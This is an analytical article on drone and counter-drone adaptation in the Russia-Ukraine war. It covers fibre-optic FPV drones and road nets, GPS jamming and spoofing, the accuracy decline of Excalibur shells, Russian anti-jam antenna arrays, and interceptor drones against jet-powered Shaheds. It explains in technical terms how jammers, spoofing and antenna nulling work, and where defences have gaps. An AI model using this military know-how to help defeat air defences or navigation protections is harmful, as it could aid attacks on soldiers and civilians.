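One of Molloy's interviewees says that "you can't jam a cable" and that demand for hunting shotguns is now huge. He says it is nearly impossible to hit a small object flying at 60 kilometres an hour with an assault rifle from 300 metres away. A rifle bullet takes almost half a second to travel that far, and in that time a drone crossing the line of fire moves seven or eight metres. A shotgun spreads its pellets over a wider area, but they are effective only to about 50 metres. A drone flying straight at the soldier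 covers that distance in three seconds, which leaves time for perhaps two shots.

The evidence that shotguns work against drones is anecdotal and comes largely from interviews and videos like those from Kursk, where trees had slowed the drones down. Soldiers who bring down a drone are also more likely to share the footage than those who miss.

Defenders can also attack the cable. In 2025 Russian troops found a Ukrainian device that used a battery-powered motor to turn a stretched line of barbed wire, which caught and broke fibres lying across it. The device can stop only drones whose cable crosses the wire, and it is unclear how many it has stopped.

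To find the pilot by following the cable on the ground, somebody would have to trace it for many kilometres through an area that enemy drones watch, and pick it out from all the others. One of Molloy's interviewees says that old fibres cover the ground around Pokrovsk so densely that they wrap around the moving parts of vehicles and can stop a vehicle within 100 metres. Listening devices and cameras can detect the drone itself without a radio signal. Israel was testing such sensors in June 2026, along with lasers and automatic guns.

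### Microwave weapons

A high-power microwave weapon also uses radio energy, but it damages the drone's electronics instead of drowning out its link, so a cable offers no protection. The weapon's range is limited because the beam weakens with distance, like any radio signal.

*A Multi-Physics Simulation Framework for High-Power Microwave Counter-Unmanned Aerial System Design* (Jafari and Anbarjafari, 2026) simulated 10,000 microwave shots, varying the aim, the orientation of the drone's wiring and the toughness of its parts. A continuous beam disabled the drone 51 per cent of the time at 20 metres and 13 per cent at 40 metres. An FPV drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers the last 20 metres in little more than a second, and its momentum may carry it into the target even after its electronics fail. Short, much stronger pulses would extend the range at which nine in ten drones fail from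 about 18 to 88 metres, but this calculation leaves out most of the random variation.

These are results from a computer model. The same paper cites a field test in which Leonidas, a microwave weapon from the American company Epirus, disabled all 49 drones in a swarm. That shows the effect is real, but defenders in a test know the drones are coming, whereas a wartime attacker picks the time and direction. Drone makers could also shield the electronics with metal, though this would add weight to a drone that already carries a heavy spool.

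### Nets over the roads

Nets, the most widespread physical defence, were in use before fibre-optic drones reached the front. Militarnyi's *Russians scale up the use of nets against drones* dates the first known Russian road nets to the summer of 2023 near Bakhmut, where they hung in separate pieces across the road. A year later, Russian troops near Kupiansk were stretching fishing nets along their routes. These reportedly worked better than chain-link fencing, on which a drone is sure to explode. TWZ's *Russians Erect Mesh Net 'Tunnel' Over A Mile Long* describes a closed tunnel on the road from Bakhmut to Chasiv Yar, where one Russian group looked after more than two kilometres of netting.

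A soft net stops a drone by tangling its propellers, Michigan Public (2026) reported from the Ukrainian town of Izium. ArmyInform's *Trucks were simply burning on the road* (2026) adds that nets make it harder for pilots to aim and weaken the effect of dropped munitions. The need for nets grew as drones flew farther. In *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects of battlefield air interdiction*, ISW cites a Ukrainian official who said that Russian drones "fully control" a highway in the Donetsk region that runs between 25 and 54 kilometres from the front.

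Ukraine gave most of the netting work to the State Special Transport Service, military engineers under the defence ministry, who started on it in April 2025. Agence France-Presse reporters watched soldiers hang green nets on four-metre poles along kilometres of road, according to the South China Morning Post's *Ukraine installs anti-drone nets over roads*. Ukrainians made some of the nets by hand, and European fishermen sent others.

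By the end of 2025, Ukraine's State Special Transport Service had installed anti-drone protection along 534 kilometres of road in seven regions, according to the Ministry of Defence's *The State Special Transport Service set up more than 534 km* (2026). The pace then rose from 4 to 8.5 kilometres a day, according to the defence minister's figures in Ukrainska Pravda's *Over 1,170 km of anti-drone road protection installed in frontline oblasts* (2026). The total had passed 2,200 kilometres by mid-November 2026, UNN reported in *На прифронтовых дорогах Украины обустроили более 2200 км антидроновой защиты* (2026) ("More than 2,200 km of anti-drone protection installed on Ukraine's frontline roads").

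The target was 4,000 kilometres of netting by the end of the year, and the government had added 1.6 billion hryvnias (over $35 million) to meet it, according to the ministry's *Ukraine to equip another 4,000 km of roads with anti-drone protection* (2026). To reach it from mid-November, crews would have had to build about 40 kilometres a day. But they had slowed down, from 215 kilometres in July to almost 170 in September, the latter according to Ukrinform's *Від початку року розгорнули понад 1560 кілометрів антидронового захисту ключових доріг* (2026) ("More than 1,560 kilometres of anti-drone protection for key roads deployed since the start of the year"). Ukraine evidently expects to need nets for years, because a strategy approved in October makes protecting routes a national priority through 2028, as Mukhina reported in *Ukraine makes its anti-drone road nets a national standard* (2026).

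Nets also need repair. The service restored nearly 38 kilometres of damaged sections in May, according to Ukrinform's *More than 820 kilometers of roads in frontline regions*, and 16.5 kilometres in July, according to the ministry's *More safe kilometres* (2026). Each month's repairs covered between 1 and 4 per cent of the netting in place. The true damage is probably greater, because combat units also make repairs. ArmyInform's *Under armored cover* (2025) describes how engineers of the 7th Air Assault Corps near Pokrovsk go out daily to mend nets and raise fallen supports, with armoured vehicles for cover and shotguns against FPV drones.

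The first nets had a fine mesh, and in the first hard frosts they iced up and collapsed under their own weight. Kabachynskyi reports in *The Last Thing Standing Between Civilians and Russian FPV Drones* that crews switched to sturdier supports and wider openings, still too small for an FPV drone to fit through. Russian forces try to burn holes in the nets for drones to fly through.

Drones can get past the nets in other ways. Bowles explains in *Anti-Drone Nets* that crews have to leave gaps wherever people need to reach a building, and that a glide bomb can tear a hole. A drone can also enter at the end of a net tunnel, land beside the road and wait for a vehicle. Soldiers in the frontline cities told Kabachynskyi that the main rule under the nets was still to drive faster.

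The number of vehicles the nets save is unknown. In Meduza's *Lines of defense* (2025), a Ukrainian military spokesperson said that successful attacks on netted routes fall "significantly", but gave no number. ArmyInform says only that the nets have caught more than one drone. A proper estimate would compare hits per journey before and after a road was netted, and would also count attacks on nearby roads, since Russian pilots may go where there is no net. Both armies keep building nets, which suggests that the nets help.

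### From electronics to glass and poles

Responsible Statecraft's *Fiber-optic drones show profound limits of 'cutting-edge' weapons* argues that if armies have to tie their drones to a wire, the link to the pilot is the flaw in every uncrewed force. It says a wire can fix this only on a static front, because thousands of drones trailing 30 miles of fibre each would entangle an army that tried to advance hundreds of miles.

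The fibres around Pokrovsk support the point about entanglement. The fighting in Kursk is partial evidence against the rest, because Russian forces used fibre-optic drones there to cut Ukrainian supply routes in a campaign where the front moved tens of kilometres, though not hundreds.

Fibre-optic drones have since spread to other wars. In 2026 the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah killed Israeli soldiers with them, and in May the Israeli army said that Hamas had them in Gaza. Israel has some of the most advanced air defences in the world, yet its troops also hung nets, cut cables and shot at the drones. A shortage of money or technology in Ukraine therefore can't explain the reliance on crude defences.

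The contest between jammers and radio-controlled drones continues despite the use of fibre-optic drones. One of Molloy's interviewees says that his side often sends a fibre-optic drone to destroy the jammer before sending in radio-controlled drones.

The adaptation cycle continued, but much of the work moved from electronics to materials and manual labour. Attackers need longer fibre and drones that can lift it to extend their range, and defenders need netting, poles and people to put them up to make a road safe. A software update can change the frequency of thousands of radios, but Ukraine's engineers needed 19 months to net 2,200 kilometres of road, and people have to install every improvement to the mesh by hand.

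## Satellite-guided weapons, changed and unchanged

A drone that flies hundreds of kilometres can't trail a fibre-optic cable, and neither can a shell or a bomb. Many of these weapons find their targets by satellite navigation, which both armies jam. Some were updated more than others, which makes for a rough natural experiment. The United States sent Ukraine Excalibur artillery shells whose design did not change as Russian jamming spread. Russia kept changing the navigation equipment on its Geran drones as Ukraine added jammers. Some American bombs fall in between, because their makers revised them only after they began to miss.

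### Why satellite signals are easy to drown out

A navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver uses the signal's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite. It needs at least four satellites because it has to find four unknowns, which are its three position coordinates and the error of its own clock.

America's GPS satellites orbit about 20,200 kilometres up, so very little of their power reaches a receiver. In *Jamming JDAM*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, electronic warfare specialist Thomas Withington puts it at about −127 decibel-milliwatts, or two ten-thousandths of a trillionth of a watt. Russia's Zhitel jammer reportedly transmits at 10 kilowatts. By Withington's figures, its signal is still more than ten million times as strong as the satellite's 30 kilometres away from the jammer.

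Much smaller jammers work too. With nothing in the way, the signal from a 1-watt jammer 10 kilometres away arrives about 10,000 times as strong as the satellite's. Because the pattern of the satellite signal is known in advance, a receiver can pick it out of far stronger noise, but a ratio of 10,000 is close to the limit for an ordinary receiver. A drone pilot can counter a jammer by moving closer to the drone or transmitting with more power, but nobody at the front can bring a satellite closer or increase its power.

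Jamming has drawbacks for the side that does it. A powerful jammer is easy to locate, and Withington suggests this helps explain some of Russia's losses of electronic warfare equipment. A jammer can also disrupt receivers on its own side, because GLONASS, the Russian satellite system, transmits some signals similar to those of GPS.

Spoofing, which means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real, can do more damage than jamming with less power. A jammed receiver usually detects that it has lost its position, while a spoofed receiver keeps steering the weapon using a false position. The format of the civilian GPS signal is public, so anyone with suitable equipment can imitate it. The military signal is encrypted, but an expert told Withington that an opponent could in theory receive it, alter it subtly and rebroadcast it at higher power.

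### What inertial sensors can save

Most guided weapons also carry inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. From a known starting point, a computer adds up these measurements to track the weapon's position without any radio signal. The weakness is that small errors add up as well. A constant error *b* in the measured acceleration puts the estimated position off by

½ × *b* × *t*²

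after a time *t*. If *b* is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the acceleration of gravity, the weapon is 18 metres off after one minute and 1.8 kilometres off after ten.

Inertial sensors therefore protect weapons best when flights are short. The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), an American kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one, can hit within 5 metres of its target with GPS and within 30 metres without it, according to RUSI. A propeller-driven Geran can spend hours in the air, so it needs to recover the satellite signal from time to time or find its position another way.

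Russia has also worked on this. The Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal quoted Beskrestnov in September 2026 as saying that Russia had upgraded the drones' inertial systems a few weeks earlier so that they could hold their course through jamming. *Ukraine finds Russia's Geran drones fitted with a compass* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian specialists found magnetometers on Gerans in October. A magnetometer measures direction from the Earth's magnetic field, so its error doesn't build up during the flight, but it can't determine the drone's position. The newest Gerans can also compare the terrain below with stored images (NV, *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation*, 2026).

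### Excalibur's fall from 55 to 7 per cent

Excalibur is a 155-millimetre artillery shell that steers itself with fins, using GPS and an inertial unit. In 2014 DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, reported that its accuracy was better than 10 metres and that 97 per cent of the shells worked properly in trials. In Ukraine, crews fired it from American M777 howitzers at targets such as enemy guns and armoured vehicles, about 25 to 40 kilometres away.

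The figures on its decline come from confidential assessments that Ukraine's military command wrote between autumn 2023 and April 2024. Ukraine shared them with the United States and other supporters, hoping to get the weapons improved. The Washington Post obtained the assessments and reported on them in May 2024, in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted. Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* adds that the researchers gathered data on nearly 3,000 shells fired around Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut between December 2022 and August 2023. In 2023 the share of confirmed hits fell from a high of 55 per cent to 7 per cent in July.

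A crew needed about two shells for each hit at the higher rate and about 14 at the lower rate. At roughly $100,000 per shell, the cost of a hit rose from under $200,000 to about $1.4 million.

The inertial unit evidently gave little protection. One probable reason is that the shell has to pick up satellite signals after it leaves the barrel, so heavy jamming can keep it from getting a first position. Its sensors also have to survive the shock of firing, which limits how precise they can be.

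The assessment attributed the decline to Russian GPS jamming, but noted that crews fired far fewer shells towards the end and that many landed where nobody could observe them. If the researchers counted those as misses, the true hit rate was higher than 7 per cent. Guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, though some don't use GPS, and nobody could explain why. Jamming may therefore be only part of the cause.

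The gunners' behaviour gives the main finding some support, since they had largely stopped using Excalibur before the United States ended deliveries around November 2023. But each shell also required slow calculations and programming that an ordinary shell doesn't need, which gave them another reason to avoid it.

Ukrainian and US officials disagree about why no fix arrived. A senior Ukrainian official told the Post that Ukraine had reported the problem to the United States and received no response. A US defence official denied that bureaucracy had caused delays and said that some solutions had come within hours or days, but gave no examples.

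### Western weapons that got a second version

JDAM is more comparable to Excalibur than the Geran is. Both weapons are American, both combine GPS with inertial sensors, and both faced Russian jammers in 2023. Ukraine began using the bombs in February. Within weeks their success rate fell, and they missed by 20 metres to 1.2 kilometres. Relying on inertial sensors alone could explain the smaller misses but hardly the larger ones. According to the assessments, Russian jammers also disturbed the navigation of some Ukrainian aircraft, so some bombs may have been released with the wrong starting position.

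In May 2023, about three months after JDAM bombs were introduced, the Americans delivered improved guidance systems for them. The Russians stepped up their jamming over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. Even so, the rate was above 60 per cent for much of the year, and Ukraine kept using the bombs. The new guidance systems clearly helped, but part of the difference from Excalibur is probably due to JDAM's inertial sensors, which don't have to survive being fired from a cannon.

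The Ground-Launched Small Diameter Bomb took longer to fix. It is a GBU-39, a small American glide bomb, with a rocket motor attached. When Ukrainian aircraft dropped the GBU-39, nearly 90 per cent hit their targets. The assessments attribute this to its small surface area, which makes it hard to detect and intercept. But that helps more against air defences than against jamming, and its jam-resistant GPS receiver may have mattered more.

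The ground-launched version did badly in Ukraine. In April 2024 William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, described a weapon that had failed because of jamming and other problems. He didn't name the weapon, but experts identified it as this one. LaPlante said of soldiers at war, "they'll try it three times and then they just throw it aside." Almost a year later the United States was preparing to send a batch with better protection against jamming, according to The War Zone's *Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb Headed To Ukraine*.

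Western drones had similar trouble. The Californian company Skydio sent hundreds of its small X2 reconnaissance drones to Ukraine early in the war, and Russian electronic warfare sent many of them off course. In 2024 its chief executive, Adam Bry, admitted to The Wall Street Journal that the X2 had not been very successful at the front. Skydio's staff travelled to Ukraine repeatedly to collect feedback. The next model, the X10, has a radio that changes frequency automatically when jammed, and it can navigate without GPS. Skydio had to replace its drone, whereas JDAM's makers could improve the guidance of a weapon already in use.

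### How an antenna can ignore a jammer

Russia's main protection for the Geran is an anti-jam antenna, a group of small antennas, or elements, that suppresses signals from the directions of jammers. A jammer's signal reaches each element at a slightly different time, depending on the jammer's direction. With two elements, a processor can shift one element's signal until its jamming lines up with the other's, then subtract the two to remove the jamming. A satellite's signal remains after the subtraction because it arrives from another direction, with a different delay.

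With *N* elements, the processor multiplies the signal from each one by a weight, which sets its strength and timing, and adds up the results. Let *w*₁ to *w*ₙ be the weights, with *n* equal to *N*, and let *a*₁ to *a*ₙ describe how one jammer's signal arrives at the elements. The antenna suppresses that jammer if

*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ = 0.

Each jamming direction adds one such equation. The processor sets *N* weights, but multiplying them all by the same number only makes the output stronger or weaker. That leaves *N* − 1 free choices, so the processor can satisfy at most *N* − 1 equations. With *N* jammers in separate directions, the only solution in general is to set every weight to zero, which blocks the satellite signals too.

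In practice, the limit is often lower. Jamming that bounces off the ground or the drone's own wings arrives from extra directions, and cancelling it uses up some of the free choices. The antenna also loses sensitivity in a patch of sky around each jammer and may lose the signal of a satellite there. The processor never cancels a signal perfectly, so a very strong jammer close by can still get through.

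Two jammers side by side lie in almost the same direction from a distant drone, so its antenna can suppress them nearly as easily as one. To exceed the antenna's limit, the defenders need jammers in different places. Beskrestnov's rule of thumb, reported by 24 Kanal, was that Ukraine had to keep 16 jammers around a Shahed with a 16-element antenna. This fits the formula, by which such an antenna can suppress only 15.

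### From four elements to 32

Russia has raised the number of elements in steps, and older antennas have passed down to cheaper drones.

| Elements | Jamming directions it can suppress, at most | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | Earlier Shaheds, later the smaller Gerbera |
| 8 | 7 | A Shahed that attacked Poltava |
| 12 | 11 | Shaheds and glide bombs by April 2025, later the Gerbera |
| 16 | 15 | Shaheds, the maximum until September 2026 |
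| 20 | 19 | Expected on Shaheds in September 2026 |
| 24 | 23 | Planned for Russian mass production in 2027 |
| 32 | 31 | A Geran-4, photographed in September 2026 |

Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, described the move from four antenna elements to 16. Militarnyi's *Does Russia have another manufacturer of “Kometa”?* interprets the eight-element antenna as a response to Ukraine's growing number of jammers. By April 2025 Russia was putting 12-element antennas on glide bombs as well as drones, amid reports that Ukraine's Lima jammer was working against the bombs, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Begins Equipping Aerial Bombs with 12-Channel Kometa Antennas*.

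The Gerbera, which Russia first used mainly as a decoy, initially flew with no protection for its satellite navigation. Beskrestnov told RBC-Ukraine that Russia had wanted to save money on the drone. Russia later fitted it with the four-element antennas that had become obsolete on Shaheds, and then with 12-element ones.

On 12 September 2026 Beskrestnov, one of Ukraine's best-informed specialists, predicted that Shaheds would carry 20-element antennas within the month. On 30 September he published photographs of one with 32 elements. The Insider's *New anti-jamming antenna on Russian Geran-4 drone resembles design by Chinese company* (2026) reports that no Russian drone had previously carried more than 16, so Russia seems to have skipped the 20-element step. This made it harder for the defenders to know how many jammers to order.

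Russia bought much of the engineering. The Insider traced the new antenna's design to Harxon, a Chinese manufacturer whose employees had written in earlier correspondence that it was developing a 32-element model. An engraved mark on the housing points to Alabuga, the Russian industrial zone that builds Gerans, so Russia may have moved part of the production there. Harxon has denied that the employee The Insider identified was acting for the company.

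In The Insider's partly conjectural account of how Russia develops such parts, buyers order small batches from online marketplaces, test them in operation against jamming, and place large orders with the makers whose equipment works best. In some cases they may then license the design for production in Russia. This process resembles an adaptation cycle in which suppliers do the inventing. Fitting a part can also require changing the drone. According to NV, Beskrestnov concluded from wreckage that the factory had altered the Shahed's airframe to make room for the Chinese antennas.

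An extra antenna element adds cost and weight to each drone, but an extra jamming site needs land, electricity, maintenance and often a crew. If each jammer can affect a Geran within 10 kilometres, Ukraine, which covers about 600,000 square kilometres, would need roughly 31,000 sites to put 16 jammers within range of every point in the country. Exceeding the limit of a 32-element antenna would take about 61,000 sites. Longer-range jammers would reduce both numbers, and Ukraine can concentrate on likely targets and routes, but the requirement would still double. Officials and experts cited in *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* (Livingstone, 2026) also estimate that each upgraded Shahed takes about twice as many jammers.

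Beskrestnov says Russia can add antenna elements more easily than Ukraine can add jamming sites, and the expert quoted by Hvylya calls the expansion of jamming "an endless process". Ukraine keeps jamming because many jet-powered drones in the attacks on Kyiv still fly by satellite and inertial navigation without a pilot. It also shoots drones down, which works whatever antenna they carry.

### How far the comparison holds

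The Excalibur figures show what happened to a weapon nobody revised, but no similar series exists for the Geran. Russia doesn't publish hit rates, and Ukrainian counts of drones that got through depend on guns, missiles and interceptor drones as well as jamming. The evidence that the antennas work is that Ukraine needs more jammers to counter them and Russia keeps buying them. Measuring how much accuracy each revision restored would require hit rates for Gerans with old and new antennas on the same routes in the same weeks.

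The Geran drone was also easier to revise than the guided shell, partly because it has more room for antennas. GPS signals have a wavelength of about 19 centimetres, and designers commonly place antenna elements about half that far apart, so a square array of 32 would be about half a metre across. That can fit on a Geran, but a shell 15.5 centimetres wide has room for only a few elements. A slow drone may also recover its position between two jammed areas, while a shell is in the air for only a minute or two and often comes down inside the jammed area around its target.

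Military GPS receivers contain classified technology, so the work on Excalibur stayed with the Americans. Ukrainian technicians couldn't change a receiver the way they change a drone radio's software. Russia's buyers, by contrast, could try several commercial antennas. They also had many more trials to learn from, since Russia launches thousands of long-range drones a month, while the Excalibur study covered fewer than 3,000 shells over nine months.

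Some of the causation may run the other way, since the United States could have decided not to revise Excalibur partly because its value was already falling. By 2023 cheap FPV drones were taking over some of Excalibur's targets, and an army that has a cheaper way to hit a vehicle has less reason to press for a better shell.

Some weapons remained effective without being changed. Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile resisted jamming better because it also used two other navigation systems, one of which matches the terrain to a stored map. The air-dropped GBU-39 still hit its target nearly 90 per cent of the time months after it arrived in November 2023. Both designs had some protection against jamming from the start, but Ukrainian officials expected weapons that worked in 2024 to become less effective within a year.

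Hit rates also don't directly measure military value. A Ukrainian official described firing a guided rocket at a pontoon bridge, where an error of 10 metres puts it in the water. The same error hardly matters against a large fuel depot, and a drone that misses a power station by 200 metres may still hit a block of flats. A Gerbera used as a decoy doesn't need to hit anything, as long as Ukrainian crews use up ammunition on it.

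## Interceptor drones against propeller and jet drones

Ukraine has to shoot down the Gerans whose antennas let them resist jamming, and for years it had no cheap way to do this at a distance. Machine guns on pickup trucks could hit a drone only if it flew low and close to the crew. Missiles could reach almost any drone but cost far more than their targets. In 2025 Ukraine began to address this problem with interceptor drones, which are small, fast aircraft that destroy other drones in the air. A year later Russia responded with large numbers of jet-powered drones.

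### Cheaper than the target

By most public estimates, Russia pays between $20,000 and $50,000 for a propeller-driven Shahed. An American Patriot air-defence missile costs about $4 million, and fighter aircraft's missiles cost from several hundred thousand dollars to more than a million. Most Ukrainian interceptor drones of the 2025 generation cost between $2,000 and $5,000. If a $3,000 interceptor hits one time in three, Ukraine spends $9,000 per kill, less than half the price of the cheapest Shahed.

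There were also too few missiles. Lockheed Martin built about 600 of the newest Patriot missiles in 2025. Russia launched 2,500 drones between 11 and 17 May 2026, according to Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi's *A war of drones* (2026), an analysis for the Ukrainian data-journalism site Texty.

Shooting down a drone with a $4 million Patriot missile may be worth the money if it saves a power station, but Ukraine needs its Patriots against ballistic missiles, which no interceptor drone can stop.

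### From the first hits to 92 per cent

FPV pilots at the front began ramming Russian reconnaissance drones in 2024. Those drones fly slowly and often circle over one area. Shaheds are faster and cross the country at night, so intercepting them required faster drones, thermal cameras and access to radar data. By mid-2025 interceptor drones had brought down Shaheds too, and in July Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, set a goal of producing 1,000 interceptors a day.

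Mass production started that year, but Harasym and colleagues date large-scale use to 2026. Interceptor drones flew nearly 55 per cent more sorties in March than in February, and by May they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types. In May, Ukraine stopped 92 per cent of Shahed-type drones, according to Molloy's figures. Guns, missiles and jammers also contributed to that rate.

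Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July. In Adamowski's *Ukrainian industry scrambles to field interceptors against Russian jet drones* (2026), a manager at Grim Tech, a Ukrainian interceptor maker, said that Russia now attacks Kyiv almost only with jets because the older interceptors stopped around 90 per cent of the older drones. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate this shift. The criticism has some merit, because Russia had flown small numbers of an early jet model, the Geran-3, in 2025.

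### One interception from radar to impact

An interception begins when a radar or an acoustic sensor, a microphone that picks up engine noise, detects a drone. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* describes a network that combines airborne and ground radars with other sensors and software. People choose where to put the equipment, keep it running and move it when Russia finds it.

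Software merges the sensor reports into tracks on a shared map, and officers divide the sky into sectors and assign targets to crews. *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (ABC News, 2026) describes a night Associated Press reporters spent with one such crew near Kyiv. The crew's commander, Volodymyr Serdiuk, watched a tablet linked to a central radar system. A circle on the map marked the airspace his unit had to protect. When a red marker raced across the map, someone shouted "Exit!" and the crew looked up, but the jet drone was already out of reach of their machine guns.

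A crew with interceptor drones has more to do before the target arrives. Someone has to charge the batteries, arm the interceptor and put it where it can launch at once. The pilot then uses radar data to fly it towards a point ahead of the target, because its camera can't make out a Shahed from several kilometres away. For the last few hundred metres the pilot steers by the camera, unless the interceptor has automatic target tracking. The interceptor hits the target or explodes next to it.

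Someone also has to establish what happened, and interception rates depend on thousands of these judgements. On the night the reporters watched, an explosion lit the sky several kilometres away. Official channels attributed it to the Russian drone, but witnesses at the site said it was a Ukrainian air-defence rocket.

### Why a faster target upsets every stage

A propeller-driven Geran flies at about 180 kilometres an hour. Jet drones fly at around 400, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026). The fastest Ukrainian interceptors in use in September typically reached 300 to 400.

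Suppose an interceptor flies at 300 kilometres an hour. It gains on the propeller drone from behind at 120 kilometres an hour, so a pilot who spots the target at 500 metres has 15 seconds to line up and can try again after a miss. The jet is faster than the interceptor, so the pilot has to meet it from the front. The two then close at 700 kilometres an hour and cover the last 500 metres in about two and a half seconds. A pilot who misses can't catch up with the jet to try again.

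Speed also affects where the crews have to be. Let *R* be the distance at which a crew gets its warning, *v* the speed of the target, *τ* the time the crew needs to launch, and *u* the speed of the interceptor. The interceptor can reach the nearest point on the target's path in time if that point is no farther from the crew than

*u* × (*R* / *v* − *τ*).

| Situation | Flying time left after launch | Crew's reach |
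|---|---|---|
| Propeller drone, warning at 20 km, launch in 2 minutes, interceptor at 300 km/h | 4 min 40 s | 23 km |
| Jet at 400 km/h, everything else unchanged | 1 min | 5 km |
| Jet, interceptor at 450 km/h | 1 min | 7.5 km |
| Jet, launch in 1 minute | 2 min | 10 km |
| Jet, warning at 40 km | 4 min | 20 km |

The jet is a little over twice as fast, but the crew's reach falls to about a fifth because the launch takes as long as before. Crews that could stand 47 kilometres apart along a line must now stand 10 kilometres apart, so the same line needs almost five times as many. In this example, a longer warning helps far more than a faster interceptor. The formula leaves out the climb, which reduces the reach further because the jets fly much higher. It also leaves out chasing the target after it has passed, which can work only if the interceptor is faster.

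Gun crews lost even more time. Their window to react can shrink from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola's *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (2026). The drones' higher speed alone would cut it to about 27 seconds. Altitude probably accounts for much of the remaining reduction, because a gun covers a dome of airspace and a drone near the top crosses only a short stretch of it. A former US Marine who volunteers with Serdiuk's crew said even drones passing directly overhead fly too high for accurate fire.

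Russia worsens the shortage of crews by sending small groups of jet drones to different regions at once. Ukraine had been using electronic warfare and AI to steer incoming drones into narrow corridors where interceptors were waiting, and the jet drones also strain this method.

### How many get through, and who counts them

According to *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026), Ukraine intercepted only 50 to 60 per cent of jet drones in the summer of 2026, so 400 to 500 of every 1,000 got through. Ukraine's General Staff reported a rate of 77.4 per cent for the last week of November, at which 226 of every 1,000 would get through. In May, Ukraine intercepted 92 per cent of the older drones, a rate at which 80 of every 1,000 would get through.

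Almost every published rate comes from Ukrainian officials, who have reasons both to reassure the public and to press allies for more weapons. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reported Zelensky's September figure on the 27th, before the month was over. Three days later, *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (NV, 2026) reported a much higher rate, but that was a record. The General Staff's monthly figures for October are in *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (Armed Forces of Ukraine, 2026). *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), a newsletter, adds up the Air Force's daily reports. The most recent figure, from commander-in-chief Mykhailo Drapatyi, is in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026).

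| Period in 2026 | Source of the rate | Share stopped | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Molloy | 92% | Shahed-type drones |
| Summer | Muchitsch | 50–60% | Jets |
| Most of September | Zelensky | about 55% | 2,730 jets |
| 30 September | Air Force | 84% | Jets, shot down or jammed |
| October | General Staff | 66% | Jets |
| October | General Staff | 89% | Propeller-driven Shaheds |
| 14–24 October | ISW | about 74% | Jets |
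| November | Owl Insight | about 73% | 2,809 jets in night attacks |
| 22–28 November | General Staff | 77.4% | 1,126 jets |
| Early December | Drapatyi | at least 80% | Jets, with no count given |

Combining figures from different counts can produce impossible results, such as more interceptions than launches. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 7,143 Shahed-family drones and their decoys as intercepted, while the General Staff counted 6,473 launches. Only the ministry's total includes Gerberas and a decoy called Parodiya.

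The overall interception rate also depends on the mix of drones. In the last week of November, Ukraine stopped 83 per cent of all long-range attack drones, again counting Gerberas and Parodiyas, according to Центр журналистских расследований's *На этой неделе ПВО обезвредила 83% дронов РФ, которые атаковали Украину* (2026) ("This week air defence neutralised 83% of the Russian drones that attacked Ukraine"). *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Ukraine failed to shoot down 255 jets but only about 70 of the slower drones. If Russia replaced those slower drones with jets, the overall rate would fall towards the 77 per cent rate for jets, even if the defence did not change.

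Night-only counts seem to give higher interception rates. Owl Insight's figures imply just under 6,000 launches in October, including decoys, which is fewer than the General Staff counted without decoys. The night reports therefore miss hundreds of drones. If ISW also relied on those reports, this could help explain why its October rate is eight points above the General Staff's, though neither has explained the difference. Interception rates probably also differ between jet models, since the General Staff put the rate for the Geran-4 at nearly 60 per cent, according to Murdoch's *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones, General Staff says* (2026).

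The General Staff's series is the safest to compare over time, and it shows that interception improved from October to late November, but Russia was also launching more jets. The October percentages imply that Russia launched roughly 3,900 that month, or about 126 a day, of which 43 a day got through. In the last week of November, Russia launched 161 a day and 36 got through. At summer interception rates, about 19 to 24 a day would have got through in July, so more were getting through in late November even though Ukraine's defence was much better by then.

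### What raised the rate

Most of the faster interceptors came too late to be the full explanation. In early September the manufacturer General Cherry was still developing a version of its Bullet interceptor that would fly at about 450 kilometres an hour. Going from 300 to 450 takes more than three times the power, because the power needed to overcome air resistance rises with the cube of speed. The motors and batteries then produce more heat. A company manager told Adamowski that General Cherry had to change the frame and use more heat-resistant materials. Crews were starting to train on another new model that cools its batteries. Grim Tech wanted to present a jet-powered interceptor by the end of October, with a top speed of 500 to 700 kilometres an hour.

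The STING S, another fast interceptor, had shot down its first jet drones by 22 September and was moving towards mass production. On 1 October, the day after the Air Force reported its 84 per cent peak, manufacturers expected to need up to six more months to build enough of the new interceptors and train their pilots. A single peak is weak evidence, but so few of the new interceptors can hardly have caused it. They probably contributed more to the November rate. In late October ISW called interceptor drones the most effective part of the defence against jet drones, but did not say how many they had shot down.

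Fighter aircraft account for a large and better-documented share. Drapatyi says American-made F-16s shoot down 40 per cent of all the jet drones Ukraine downs. At his overall rate of 80 per cent, F-16s would down 320 of every 1,000 jet drones and everything else would down 480. Without the F-16s, the rate would drop to 48 per cent, slightly below the summer level. This somewhat overstates their importance, because other crews would get a chance at some of the same drones. Nobody has published the F-16s' share for the summer, so their contribution to the rise is unknown.

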